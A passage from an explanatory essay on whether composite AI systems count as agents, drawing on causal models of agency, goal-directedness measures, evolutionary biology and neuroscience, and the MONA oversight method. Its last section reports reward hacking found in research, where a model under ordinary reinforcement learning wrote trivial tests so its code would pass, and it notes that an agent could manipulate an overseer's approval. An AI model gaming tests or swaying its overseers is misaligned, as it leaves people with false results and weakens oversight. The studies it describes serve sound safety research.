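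The result settles a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues attribute to Christiano, who questioned a common method of inferring a system's incentives from a causal diagram. Applied to a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, the method implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, which is plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct detailed diagram has two agents, and they suggested a coarser diagram with one. Proposition 17 proves that the coarser diagram is valid.

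The example is good evidence that inspecting each part's goal can miss the goal of the whole. It is weaker evidence for the argument from neurons, because the actor and the critic are both agents by the same definition. The pair's goal was also unsurprising, since engineers join a critic to an actor to obtain reward.

### Countries as agents

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation that treats collective agency as a matter of degree. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has utility

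$$a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution, $Q_W$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered the citizens' taste for pollution, $a$, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out what the countries would then choose. They tried to predict those choices with a coarse model in which the only players were the five countries, each with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences.

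They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level that maximises their total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random-dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline always predicted the outcome with no change in preferences. The errors below are average absolute errors in pollution, summed over the five countries.

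| Voting rule | Error of the coarse model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The VCG result is mostly a check on the method, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility, so an exact coarse model must exist. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its error of 89% below the baseline is more informative. Under the random-dictator rule, the outcome depends on which citizen is drawn. The coarse model cannot predict this, and it does worse than the baseline. The same kind of citizens can therefore form a country that behaves much like one agent or one that does not, depending on how the country combines their votes.

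The simulation is weaker evidence than its large improvements suggest. Those improvements are measured against a constant guess rather than a rival model without agents, and a network that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences might have done just as well. The citizens are also already agents, each choosing a best response, so the simulation cannot show how non-agents would form an agent.

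### A brain and two pipelines

A person easily meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because anyone who learns that the hot and cold taps have been swapped will reach for the other tap. This does not conflict with Proposition 16, because brains do not meet its third condition. Neurons do not have independent mechanisms, since the strength of a neuron's connections changes with activity elsewhere in the brain. Brains are agents whose parts are perhaps not agents, but those parts do not have fixed rules.

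If the developer of the software-repair pipeline never changes the weights, the instructions or the connecting code, every call will keep turning a given input into the same outputs with the same probabilities, even if the company starts to sell its product in a country where the repairs break the law. Each mechanism is therefore independent, and a coarse model that meets the other conditions cannot show the pipeline to be a non-trivial agent. The developer might well rebuild the pipeline, and the two together would then count as an agent.

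In a third system, a developer regularly retrains the same pipeline's calls on whether the finished repair succeeds. If the standard of success changes to favour shorter code, retraining gradually changes the calls' rules to produce it. The pipeline together with its retraining adapts to the consequences of its outputs, so it meets the definition, and Proposition 16 is no reassurance here. It is less clear whether it also satisfies the best-response condition. Real training seldom finds the best possible setting, although Jørgensen and colleagues allow looser standards of rationality for this reason. Their models also describe mechanisms in equilibrium, while parts that learn at the same time may cycle without ever reaching one.

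### Fixed programs that plan

The fixed pipeline is reassuring only if "agent" means what Kenton and colleagues mean by it. The chess program built from logic gates plans ahead by rules that never change, and it is an agent by the predictive definition. So is the slow version made of one-bit model calls, even though each call has an independent mechanism. This does not contradict Proposition 16, which uses a different definition of "agent", but a safety inspector could not use a certificate from the proposition to rule out that the system is playing to win.

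Kenton and colleagues discuss a milder form of the problem. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, they treat reinforcement learning's training process as an agent, but the policy it produces is frozen once training ends and generally is not an agent. They regard this as an insight, not just an inconvenience, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

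This answer is less convincing for a program that can learn about consequences while it runs. Suppose an assistant built on a frozen language model learns from a sentence in its prompt that the "archive" command now deletes files, and it stops using the command. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they mention ordinary language as an easy way to inform people, which is also how the assistant was informed. If the sentence in the prompt counts as part of the change to the world, the assistant has adapted and is an agent. If it counts as just another input, the assistant is not an agent, because its rule from inputs to outputs has not changed.

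MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a closely related criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, pointing out that nothing in the definition determines which variables are mechanisms. Someone can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only when they are included. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables is a frame and that a coarser choice may affect whether the procedure finds agents. The missing arrow from the display to the button is an example of the same problem, because without it a part's rule appears to respond to something that the part only reads.

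Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. Systems in the first class react to the current input without memory. Those in the second have memory but process information by fixed rules. In the third, the system's own past activity changes the rules. They argue that only the third class can contain agents, though belonging to it is not enough. They also think behaviour alone is misleading, because the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside.

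By that standard, neither the fixed chess program nor the frozen assistant is an agent, no matter what input it reads. But memory and rules are hard to separate in a computer, because stored data can serve as a program. If an assistant with frozen weights writes itself new instructions in a file and then follows them, its rules have changed if those instructions count as rules, but not if only the weights do.

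### Scoring behaviour

An alternative is to leave mechanisms aside and measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, which is closer to the predictive definition. For a single decision $D$, MacDermott and colleagues define the goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ towards a utility $\mathcal U$ as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \text{inputs}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

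where $n$ is the number of options. The predictions $\pi'$ come from hypothetical agents of every level of skill at pursuing $\mathcal U$, each as random as its level of skill allows. The score is therefore the improvement over blind guessing that an observer gets by assuming the goal. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$, and one that moves at random scores 0.

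This measure can give a high score to a fixed policy, so the chess program is no longer a special problem. It also applies to a pipeline as a whole, whatever its parts are. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues measured how strongly the best policy appeared to pursue its actual reward. The score was 37.8 with one goal square and 16.8 with three. Many policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weak evidence that a policy is pursuing it. Likewise, there is little reason to credit a repair pipeline with a goal if it fixes only trivial bugs.

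The measure also depends on which variables are chosen. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us very little. If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low, which is a serious limitation when looking for goals that arose by accident. The score can also change with circumstances, so two almost identical policies may get very different scores if an early difference takes them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, may separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

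Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that success at a task depends on ability as well as on goal-directedness. They define the latter as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

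A weak model can therefore get full marks by doing its best. To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers test it on each subtask separately and use the results to simulate its score on the whole task. In one task, the model had to measure the heights of three to five blocks with an instrument whose typical error was 10%, then build the tallest two-block tower it could. Models could repeat a measurement to improve the estimate. Many did so when estimating a height was the only task, but took too few measurements when they also had to build a tower.

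Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and even the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, appeared to fall slightly short on some tasks. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced those models. Still, doing every subtask well did not guarantee that a model would use the same skills for the larger task, which counts against simply inferring how a whole will behave from its parts. However, the tester must supply the goal that the measure uses. The measure can show that a repair pipeline is not fully using its abilities to make repairs, but not that it is pursuing a different goal.

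Some researchers therefore test behaviour and also examine the model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language-model agent that has to reach a goal in a two-dimensional grid. The researchers could decode a rough map from the agent's internal activity, including its own position and the goal's, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. They conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough to characterise how agents represent and pursue their objectives. Finding such representations would be harder in a composite, because the map might be in one model call and the plan in another, linked by an ordinary text file.

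## How selection on whole organisms shapes neurons

Most ways of wiring neurons together would produce twitching or no behavior at all. Animal brains can guide animals to food and away from hawks because natural selection over generations and learning from reward within one lifetime adjusted their neurons according to how the whole animal fared. Nobody arranged the neurons the way a programmer arranged the chess machine's gates. Both processes are forms of whole-system selection, which means any process that keeps or changes parts according to how well the whole performs.

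### Why a neuron's genes depend on the animal

Of an animal's cells, only eggs and sperm leave descendants in the next generation. They carry copies of the genes in its neurons, because all of the animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg. A gene that affects how neurons grow or fire can therefore spread only when whole animals reproduce.

Suppose a mutation makes a mouse's neurons live longer but also makes the mouse slower to notice hawks. The mutation can't spread within a mouse that inherits it, because every neuron already has it. Hawks catch more of the mice that carry it, so it becomes rarer in the population.

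Neurons may compete for survival, as Dennett suggests, and still be shaped by selection on whole organisms. If they do compete, the neurons that survive carry the same genes as those that die. The rules of the competition, such as which chemicals keep a neuron alive, also depend on that shared genome. Competition between neurons would then persist because it helped ancestral animals, perhaps by putting idle cortex to new use.

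Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, regard the single-cell stage at the start of development as crucial to the evolution of animals from single-celled ancestors, because it makes the body's cells clones, apart from new mutations. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) concludes that there was no conflict at the origin of multicellular life, because cloned cells have identical evolutionary interests, but that conflict probably mattered later.

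A shared genome aligns cells very well but not perfectly, as cancer shows. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster differs genetically from its neighbours, and its lineage can spread at the body's expense. Researchers call such cells "cheaters" and the body's defences "policing", terms they borrow from work on insect societies (*Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, 2025).

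### Selection between and within groups

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s, found an equation that separates selection between groups from selection within them. The groups can be herds of animals or bodies made of cells. Let $z$ be an individual's trait and $w$ its fitness, meaning its number of surviving offspring, and let $Z$ and $W$ be the averages of these for a group. If all groups are the same size and offspring inherit the trait exactly, then

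$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W,Z) + \overline{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the mean fitness of the whole population and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the mean trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is positive if groups with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is the average covariance between trait and fitness within groups, which is negative if members with more of the trait have fewer offspring than the rest of their group.

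For example, suppose six animals live in pairs. An animal with $z = 1$ shares its food, and one with $z = 0$ does not. Each has fitness $2 + 4Z - z$, so sharing benefits both animals in the pair through the $4Z$ term, but the $-z$ term subtracts 1 from the sharer's fitness.

| Pair | Mean trait $Z$ | Offspring of each member | Mean fitness $W$ | Covariance within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |
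| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

The mean trait is 0.5 and the mean fitness is 3.5. The covariance between groups is

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 3.5 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0}{3} - 3.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5,$$

and the average covariance within groups is $-0.25/3 = -0.083$. Together they make 0.417, and dividing by 3.5 gives a change of 0.119. The mean trait rises from 0.5 to 0.619, which is also what a count gives, as 13 of the 21 offspring are sharers.

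In the only mixed pair, the sharer has fewer offspring than its companion. Sharing still spreads because pairs that share have more offspring in total. If every pair contributed equally to the next generation, the first term would be zero. Sharers would make up 1, 3/7 and 0 of the three pairs' respective contributions, and the mean trait would fall to 0.476.

If the two animals in the mixed pair instead had 3.5 offspring each, the second term would be zero and the mean would rise to 0.643. The second term is also zero if all members of a group are genetically identical, even if they reproduce unequally. This is the case inside an animal, where a few cells may have descendants in the next generation and neurons have none. Selection on inherited differences therefore acts almost entirely between animals.

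Biologists can get the same total without mentioning groups. *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) gives the rule that selection favours a trait if $-C + rB > 0$, where $-C$ is the effect of an individual's own trait on its fitness, $B$ is the effect of its partner's trait on it, and $r$ measures how closely the partners' traits are associated. A sharer loses 1 but gains 2 by raising its pair's average, so $-C = 1$. Its partner's sharing adds 2, so $B = 2$, and $r$ is 1/3. The sum is $5/3$, which multiplied by the trait's variance, 1/4, gives 0.417 again. Gardner and Grafen describe group selection and kin selection as equivalent accounts of one process.

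The second calculation also shows that these sharers make no real sacrifice, since each gets back more than it gives up. A neuron is a more extreme case because it gives up reproduction entirely. Its genes benefit only through other cells, for which $r$ is close to 1.

### Adaptations of a group and by-products of its members

A positive covariance between groups does not show that the groups are organised for anything. Suppose the trait is good eyesight, which helps only the animal that has it, so that fitness is $2 + z$. With the same three pairs, the between-group selection term is 0.167 and the within-group term is 0.083. Two thirds of the selection is therefore between groups, even though no animal's fitness depends on which pair it is in.

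Gardner and Grafen mention eyesight as a known difficulty for the equation's split. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, describes another approach, contextual analysis, which counts only the effect of the group's character on its members' fitness as group selection. This effect is zero in the eyesight example.

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George Williams criticised the habit of explaining traits by the good of the group, and distinguished a group's adaptations from by-products of its members' adaptations. A herd of fast deer may escape from wolves more often than a herd of slow ones, but each deer runs to save itself, so the herd's speed is a by-product of the speed of the deer. A trait is an adaptation of the herd only if selection favoured it for its benefit to the herd. This might be true of guarding, if some deer stood guard to their own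 disadvantage while others fed.

By that standard, brains are adaptations of the whole animal. A retinal cell that responds to a hawk's shadow benefits only if other cells move the legs. Its response can be explained only as part of a system that helped ancestral animals escape.

Gardner and Grafen asked when it is justified to treat a group as a single agent that tries to maximise its reproductive success. They borrowed the definition of an optimisation problem from economics, with a set of possible strategies and an objective that gives each strategy a value. The group's phenotype (its observable characteristics, including its behaviour) is its strategy, and its expected number of offspring is the objective. They then looked for mathematical links between this problem and changes in gene frequencies. One link is that if every group already has the best possible phenotype, selection changes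 no gene's frequency. Another is that if every group falls equally short of the best, at least one new gene variant would spread when rare.

All six links hold for groups of clones. Four hold if members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success. The other two fail in that case because a better group may need several different variants, and nothing ensures that they will end up in the same group. Clonal groups avoid this problem because one variant changes every member at once. None of the six links is guaranteed if members both differ genetically and compete.

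For this purpose, Gardner and Grafen found no mathematical difference between a clonal group and an individual organism. This helps explain why neurons work together, but it doesn't prove that animals have goals in the predictive sense. A tree also descends from a single cell, and its leaves and roots contribute to its reproduction. The theory treats the tree as an agent to explain its design, whether or not the tree behaves flexibly enough for a goal to predict what it does. The theory also doesn't imply that any organism reaches the best design.

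The conditions are strict, and Gardner and Grafen accept that real groups will not meet them exactly. They think the theory can still be useful where competition within the group is negligible, as it is for many traits of honeybee colonies, where workers police one another's reproduction. They also argue that this policing cannot itself be an adaptation of the colony, because a colony can have adaptations only once policing is in place.

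*Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines the theory and finds two ways to understand the links, with different implications. Another limitation is that the original model assumed a population without classes such as queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the model to insects that can live only in societies with such classes.

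### Unity of purpose

The philosopher Samir Okasha drew a related condition from cases in which parts of an organism conflict. Robert Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* quotes him as requiring that an organism's traits evolved "because of their contributions to a single overall goal", namely its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and he argues that treating an organism that lacks it as an agent gets in the way of explaining its traits.

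In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) prevent the plant from making pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed parent, so pollen rarely passes these genes on, and they may spread faster if the plant puts its resources into seeds. This male sterility can help the mitochondrial genes spread, but it is hard to explain as a way to help the plant itself reproduce.

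Wilson objects that few organisms would qualify if the condition required complete unity, because genes conflict in many species. If it allows some conflict, as Okasha seems to intend, unity becomes a matter of degree, and the condition no longer settles when to stop treating something as an agent. People also remain agents despite a lot of inner conflict. Under the predictive definition of an agent, it is better to read the condition as allowing some conflict. A few conflicting parts make it harder to predict what the whole does from a goal, but the goal can still be useful.

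Even when the parts are unified, the goal that best predicts an organism's behaviour may differ from what selection favoured. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they act to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks the evolutionary benefit probably comes from something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. An observer using a lamp and a tank without predators would therefore predict the plankton's movements better by assuming they aim to keep the light constant than by assuming they aim to avoid predators.

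Okasha also thinks that theory doesn't guarantee that natural selection maximises fitness, and that biologists must therefore show case by case that a trait is an adaptation. Engineers can't assume that selecting on whole systems will produce one with exactly the goal they selected for, or with any goal at all.

### Muir's caged hens

Natural selection on whole animals is slow and hard to control, but breeders can select whole groups deliberately. William Muir began such an experiment in 1982 with White Leghorn hens, a common egg-laying breed. Hens in shared cages often injure or kill one another by pecking, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir housed hens that shared a father in the same cage and kept or rejected each family as a group (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). For comparison, he also maintained an unselected line in single-bird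 cages.

| Measure, selected line in shared cages | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are for the second and sixth generations. By the sixth, mortality among selected hens in shared cages was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Survival also accounts for most of the extra eggs, since the number of days survived roughly doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by about 30%.

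*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes earlier work by Muir and James Craig that compared selecting groups of hens with selecting individual hens from the same base population. Group selection greatly improved survival, and the hens kept nearly perfect plumage. Individually selected hens pecked one another's feathers extensively, more of them died, and annual egg production fell. A hen that lays well by harming her companions looks like a good choice to a breeder who records each bird separately, but a cage full of her daughters does badly.

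Experiments on other species have had similar results. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (2014) describes an experiment in which Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, even though he had formed the groups at random, but selecting individuals did not work. In another experiment, the leaf area of the plant *Arabidopsis* responded to selection on groups but not to selection on individuals.

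A breeder who keeps only whole families soon has few families left, and inbreeding increases. Muir and colleagues therefore tested a compromise on Japanese quail. They selected individual birds but included relatives' performance in each bird's score. In one line, 16 birds with the same father shared a cage, so the success of the cage affected all their scores. In the other, no two birds in a cage had the same father. They selected for weight at 43 days and counted any bird that died earlier as weighing zero. Average weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

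From these data, Muir and colleagues calculated that selecting purely on group performance would produce the largest gains, but that giving it only 20% of the weight would do nearly as well. They predicted this from estimated genetic effects and did not test a range of weights. Still, the prediction suggests that whole-system results can strongly influence the parts without being the only basis for selection.

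These experiments are good evidence that selecting wholes changes how their parts treat one another, and that selecting each part on its own performance can make the whole worse, but they are not evidence that the selected wholes become agents. An observer can predict how a peaceful cage of hens will behave from what each hen is likely to do, and assuming the cage has a goal of its own adds little. The hens were also already agents before Muir's selection began. Selection on animals produced brains because flexible behaviour helped them survive, whereas the selected cages mainly needed hens that did not injure one another.

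### Learning within a lifetime

Genes do not specify the strength of every connection in a brain. Experience also changes the synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. Some of that experience reaches the synapses as a signal about how the whole animal is doing.

The best-known signal of this kind involves dopamine, a chemical that a small number of midbrain neurons release across large areas of the brain. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that these neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst after the cue instead of after the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

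Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If juice counts as 1 and the monkey expects 0.2, the error is 0.8. Each error also corrects the expectation. If the monkey starts by expecting nothing, and each delivery of juice removes a tenth of the remaining error, its expectation is 0.65 after 10 deliveries and 0.88 after 20. The burst moves to the cue because the cue unexpectedly raises the monkey's expectation of juice.

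A common model of how this error changes a synapse is the three-factor rule:

$$\Delta s = \eta \times \delta \times e.$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the synapse's strength, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the reward prediction error, and $e$ is the synapse's eligibility. Eligibility is a chemical trace that appears when the neurons on both sides of the synapse are active together and then fades, typically within seconds. The three factors in the name are activity in the neuron before the synapse, activity in the neuron after it, and the dopamine signal. If $\eta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.8$ and $e = 0.5$, the synapse strengthens by 0.04. A synapse that was not recently active has $e = 0$ and does not change.

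Every synapse that receives the signal gets roughly the same $\delta$, so a synapse that had nothing to do with the juice may strengthen by chance. Repetition largely corrects this. If the animal's expectations are right on average, the mean of $\delta$ is zero, and the average change in a synapse is

$$\eta \times \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, e).$$

Synapses therefore strengthen if their activity tends to come before better-than-expected results, and chance coincidences cancel out. As in the first term of Price's equation, the change depends on how a trait varies with the success of the whole. A synapse can come to help get juice even though nothing in it represents juice.

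The reward is still only a stand-in for reproduction. Natural selection shaped which experiences are rewarding, and sweet tastes are rewarding because sugar was a useful food for our ancestors. A rat will even work for saccharin, which contains no energy. Learning therefore fits the parts to rewards that natural selection has imperfectly matched to the animal's reproduction.

Not all learning in the brain depends on a single broadcast signal. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists reward prediction errors as one example of a global learning signal, alongside more specialised corrections, such as those the cerebellum makes to movements based on their errors. It also notes that neurons in the spinal cord can control muscles without information about where the animal is going. A defender of composite AI systems can fairly say that some parts of the brain learn from feedback on their own narrow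 tasks, but the whole animal's reproductive success determined what those tasks are and what counts as an error in them.

### Brains and language-model agents

The same paper contrasts this history with how developers build agents from language models. Feedback control is older than brains. The single-celled bacterium *E. coli*, for example, senses chemicals and adjusts its swimming to reach better surroundings. Later nervous systems added layers that modify older controllers and seldom replace them. Rival theories of the brain differ over the mechanism, but according to the paper they share the claim that predictions persist only insofar as they improve the control of action. Developers of language-model agents usually start with prediction and add control afterwards.

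The paper calls the boundary between the trained model and the software around it the "Cartesian cut", after René Descartes's division of mind from body. In the software-repair pipeline, an ordinary program may control how many times to retry, which files a call may change, and when to stop. The model receives the number of remaining attempts only if the program writes it into the prompt. In a brain, by contrast, signals about hunger, arousal and movement errors are continuously available to the circuits that select actions, without first being turned into text.

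This separation lets developers log each request, restrict tools and stop the program without retraining the model. But it also makes the system's behaviour sensitive to apparently minor changes in the wording of a prompt or the format of stored memory. Tests may therefore underestimate a model because the software around it is poor, and a small repair to that software could make the whole system much more capable.

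The cut does not show whether selection on the whole system has shaped the model. The paper states that the cut concerns how a system runs, not how developers trained it. Two repair pipelines could have identical prompts, tools and permissions even though one uses a model trained only to predict text and the other uses a model trained on whether its repairs worked. The second pipeline is more like a brain, at least in terms of selection.

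Identical parts would not be enough to remove this difference. The cloned cells of a body share an evolutionary interest only because selection acts on the bodies they form. If every call in a pipeline uses the same model, the calls resemble those cells, and the second term in Price's equation is zero. But the first term is also zero unless pipelines that perform better have more influence on later ones.

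Training on text isn't a completely neutral starting point either. The paper notes that human writing is a product of control, since it records plans, corrections and solutions that people worked out by acting in the world. A model that predicts such writing can learn how agents act even if nobody has rewarded it for completing a task. Selection on human brains may therefore affect the model indirectly, through what people wrote, although imitating a plan is different from being selected because the plan worked.

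The paper predicts that developers will weaken the cut unless something discourages them. As they train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, the models learn to make decisions that the surrounding software used to make, such as when to stop or how to recover from a mistake. This training may improve reliability on long tasks, but it may also teach a model to exploit gaps in the reward or in the software's checks. A model trained this way resembles neurons in the respect that matters most here, because the outcome of the whole task has changed how the part works.

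## What per-step oversight rewards and what it leaves out

Whether per-step oversight removes the resemblance to a brain depends on how training uses the judge's reward for each step. Researchers apply the term "process supervision" to two quite different ways of using that reward.

### Process supervision

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the process-based end, developers divide a task into pieces that people understand, then supervise the reasoning in each piece. At the outcome-based end, they train the whole system on its final results. A process-based system advising someone on iron supplements, for example, might find studies, check whether each was a randomised trial, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest, with human feedback on every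 stage.

Stuhlmüller and Byun warned that dividing a system into named components is not enough. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts what follows a move, and a third that evaluates positions and suggests moves. Its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, so the second network only has to be useful to the other two and need not contain a faithful model of the game.

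In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues proposed giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Lightman and colleagues took the method further in *Let's verify step by step* (2023). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *MONA* (2025) that such feedback doesn't necessarily prevent a system from gaming its rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning may still add up the rewards for separate steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does not add them up.

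The name still covers both methods. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) groups process supervision with other ways of supplying a reliable training signal, and treats MONA as a restriction on how far ahead training optimizes. Heath thinks the main engineering problem now is to build automated overseers good enough for MONA to work.

### Adding up the rewards

Let $s_i$ be the situation before step $i$, $\pi$ the policy that chooses an action in each situation, and $r$ the reward for a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy

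$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big( r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big),$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less. The sum is the important part. It gives an action credit for every later reward that the action makes more likely. Myopic optimisation removes the sum:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; r(s_i,\pi(s_i)).$$

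Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge gives thorough tests 0.10 and trivial ones 0.09. The program gets 0.70 if the tests were thorough and 1.00 if they were trivial, because trivial tests are easier to pass. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary reinforcement learning optimises the total reward, which is 0.80 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so it trains the model to write trivial tests. Myopic optimisation considers only the reward for the tests themselves when training that step, so it trains the model to write thorough ones. The judge gives the same reward for each step under both methods, so rewarding every step is not enough to make oversight strict.

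A purely myopic agent would be poor at tasks whose early steps bring no immediate benefit. MONA therefore splits the reward into an immediate part, $r^I$, and an approval, $r^A$:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\big( r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big).$$

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may take advice, hear the agent's explanation or spend weeks on research, but must not wait to find out what the action led to. In a companion post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight, the reward and optimisation. In MONA, all of the trained foresight comes from the reward, so training encourages a plan only to the extent that the overseer could see why its steps were a good idea.

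### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more utility by controlling it directly. In a causal diagram, this happens when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram contains paths such as

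$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the action and $s_i$ now stands for the state just after it. All the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count towards $a_i$. Theorem 3.1 concludes that the agent has a control incentive over $s_i$ and those two rewards, but not over anything later.

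The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already contains most of the claim. As in the actor-critic example, a plausible but wrong diagram can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. If the overseer bases approval on what happens next, the diagram needs an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$, and the theorem no longer applies. Even with the right diagram, the agent has an incentive to manipulate the approval for its current step, for example by convincing a human judge that a bad action will turn out well.

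### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether myopic optimisation prevents multi-step reward hacking. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In two experiments with language models, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

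One experiment implemented the testing example in full. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a Python problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code that received a higher reward the more of those tests it passed. A frozen copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The base model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated each method with ten random seeds.

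The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gradually learned to cheat. When the task was to capitalise the first and last letters of each word, it wrote tests with only one word each, while the MONA model included whole sentences. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

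In an interview, Filan (2025) asked MONA co-author David Lindner why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too. If the grader rewards only correctness, an easy test gets the same reward as a hard one and is quicker to write. Lindner answered that the grader was probably somewhat biased towards more comprehensive tests, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He also thought that, with equal rewards, the model would keep its initial tendency to write reasonable tests, since nothing would push it away from them.

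Filan's question limits what the experiment proves. Myopic optimisation removed the pressure to write easy tests, but either the grader or the model's habits from before this training must have favoured good ones. The comparison is still fair because both methods used the same grader. Lindner argued that a somewhat biased grader is a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't assess tests exactly but would find ten copies of the same test odd.

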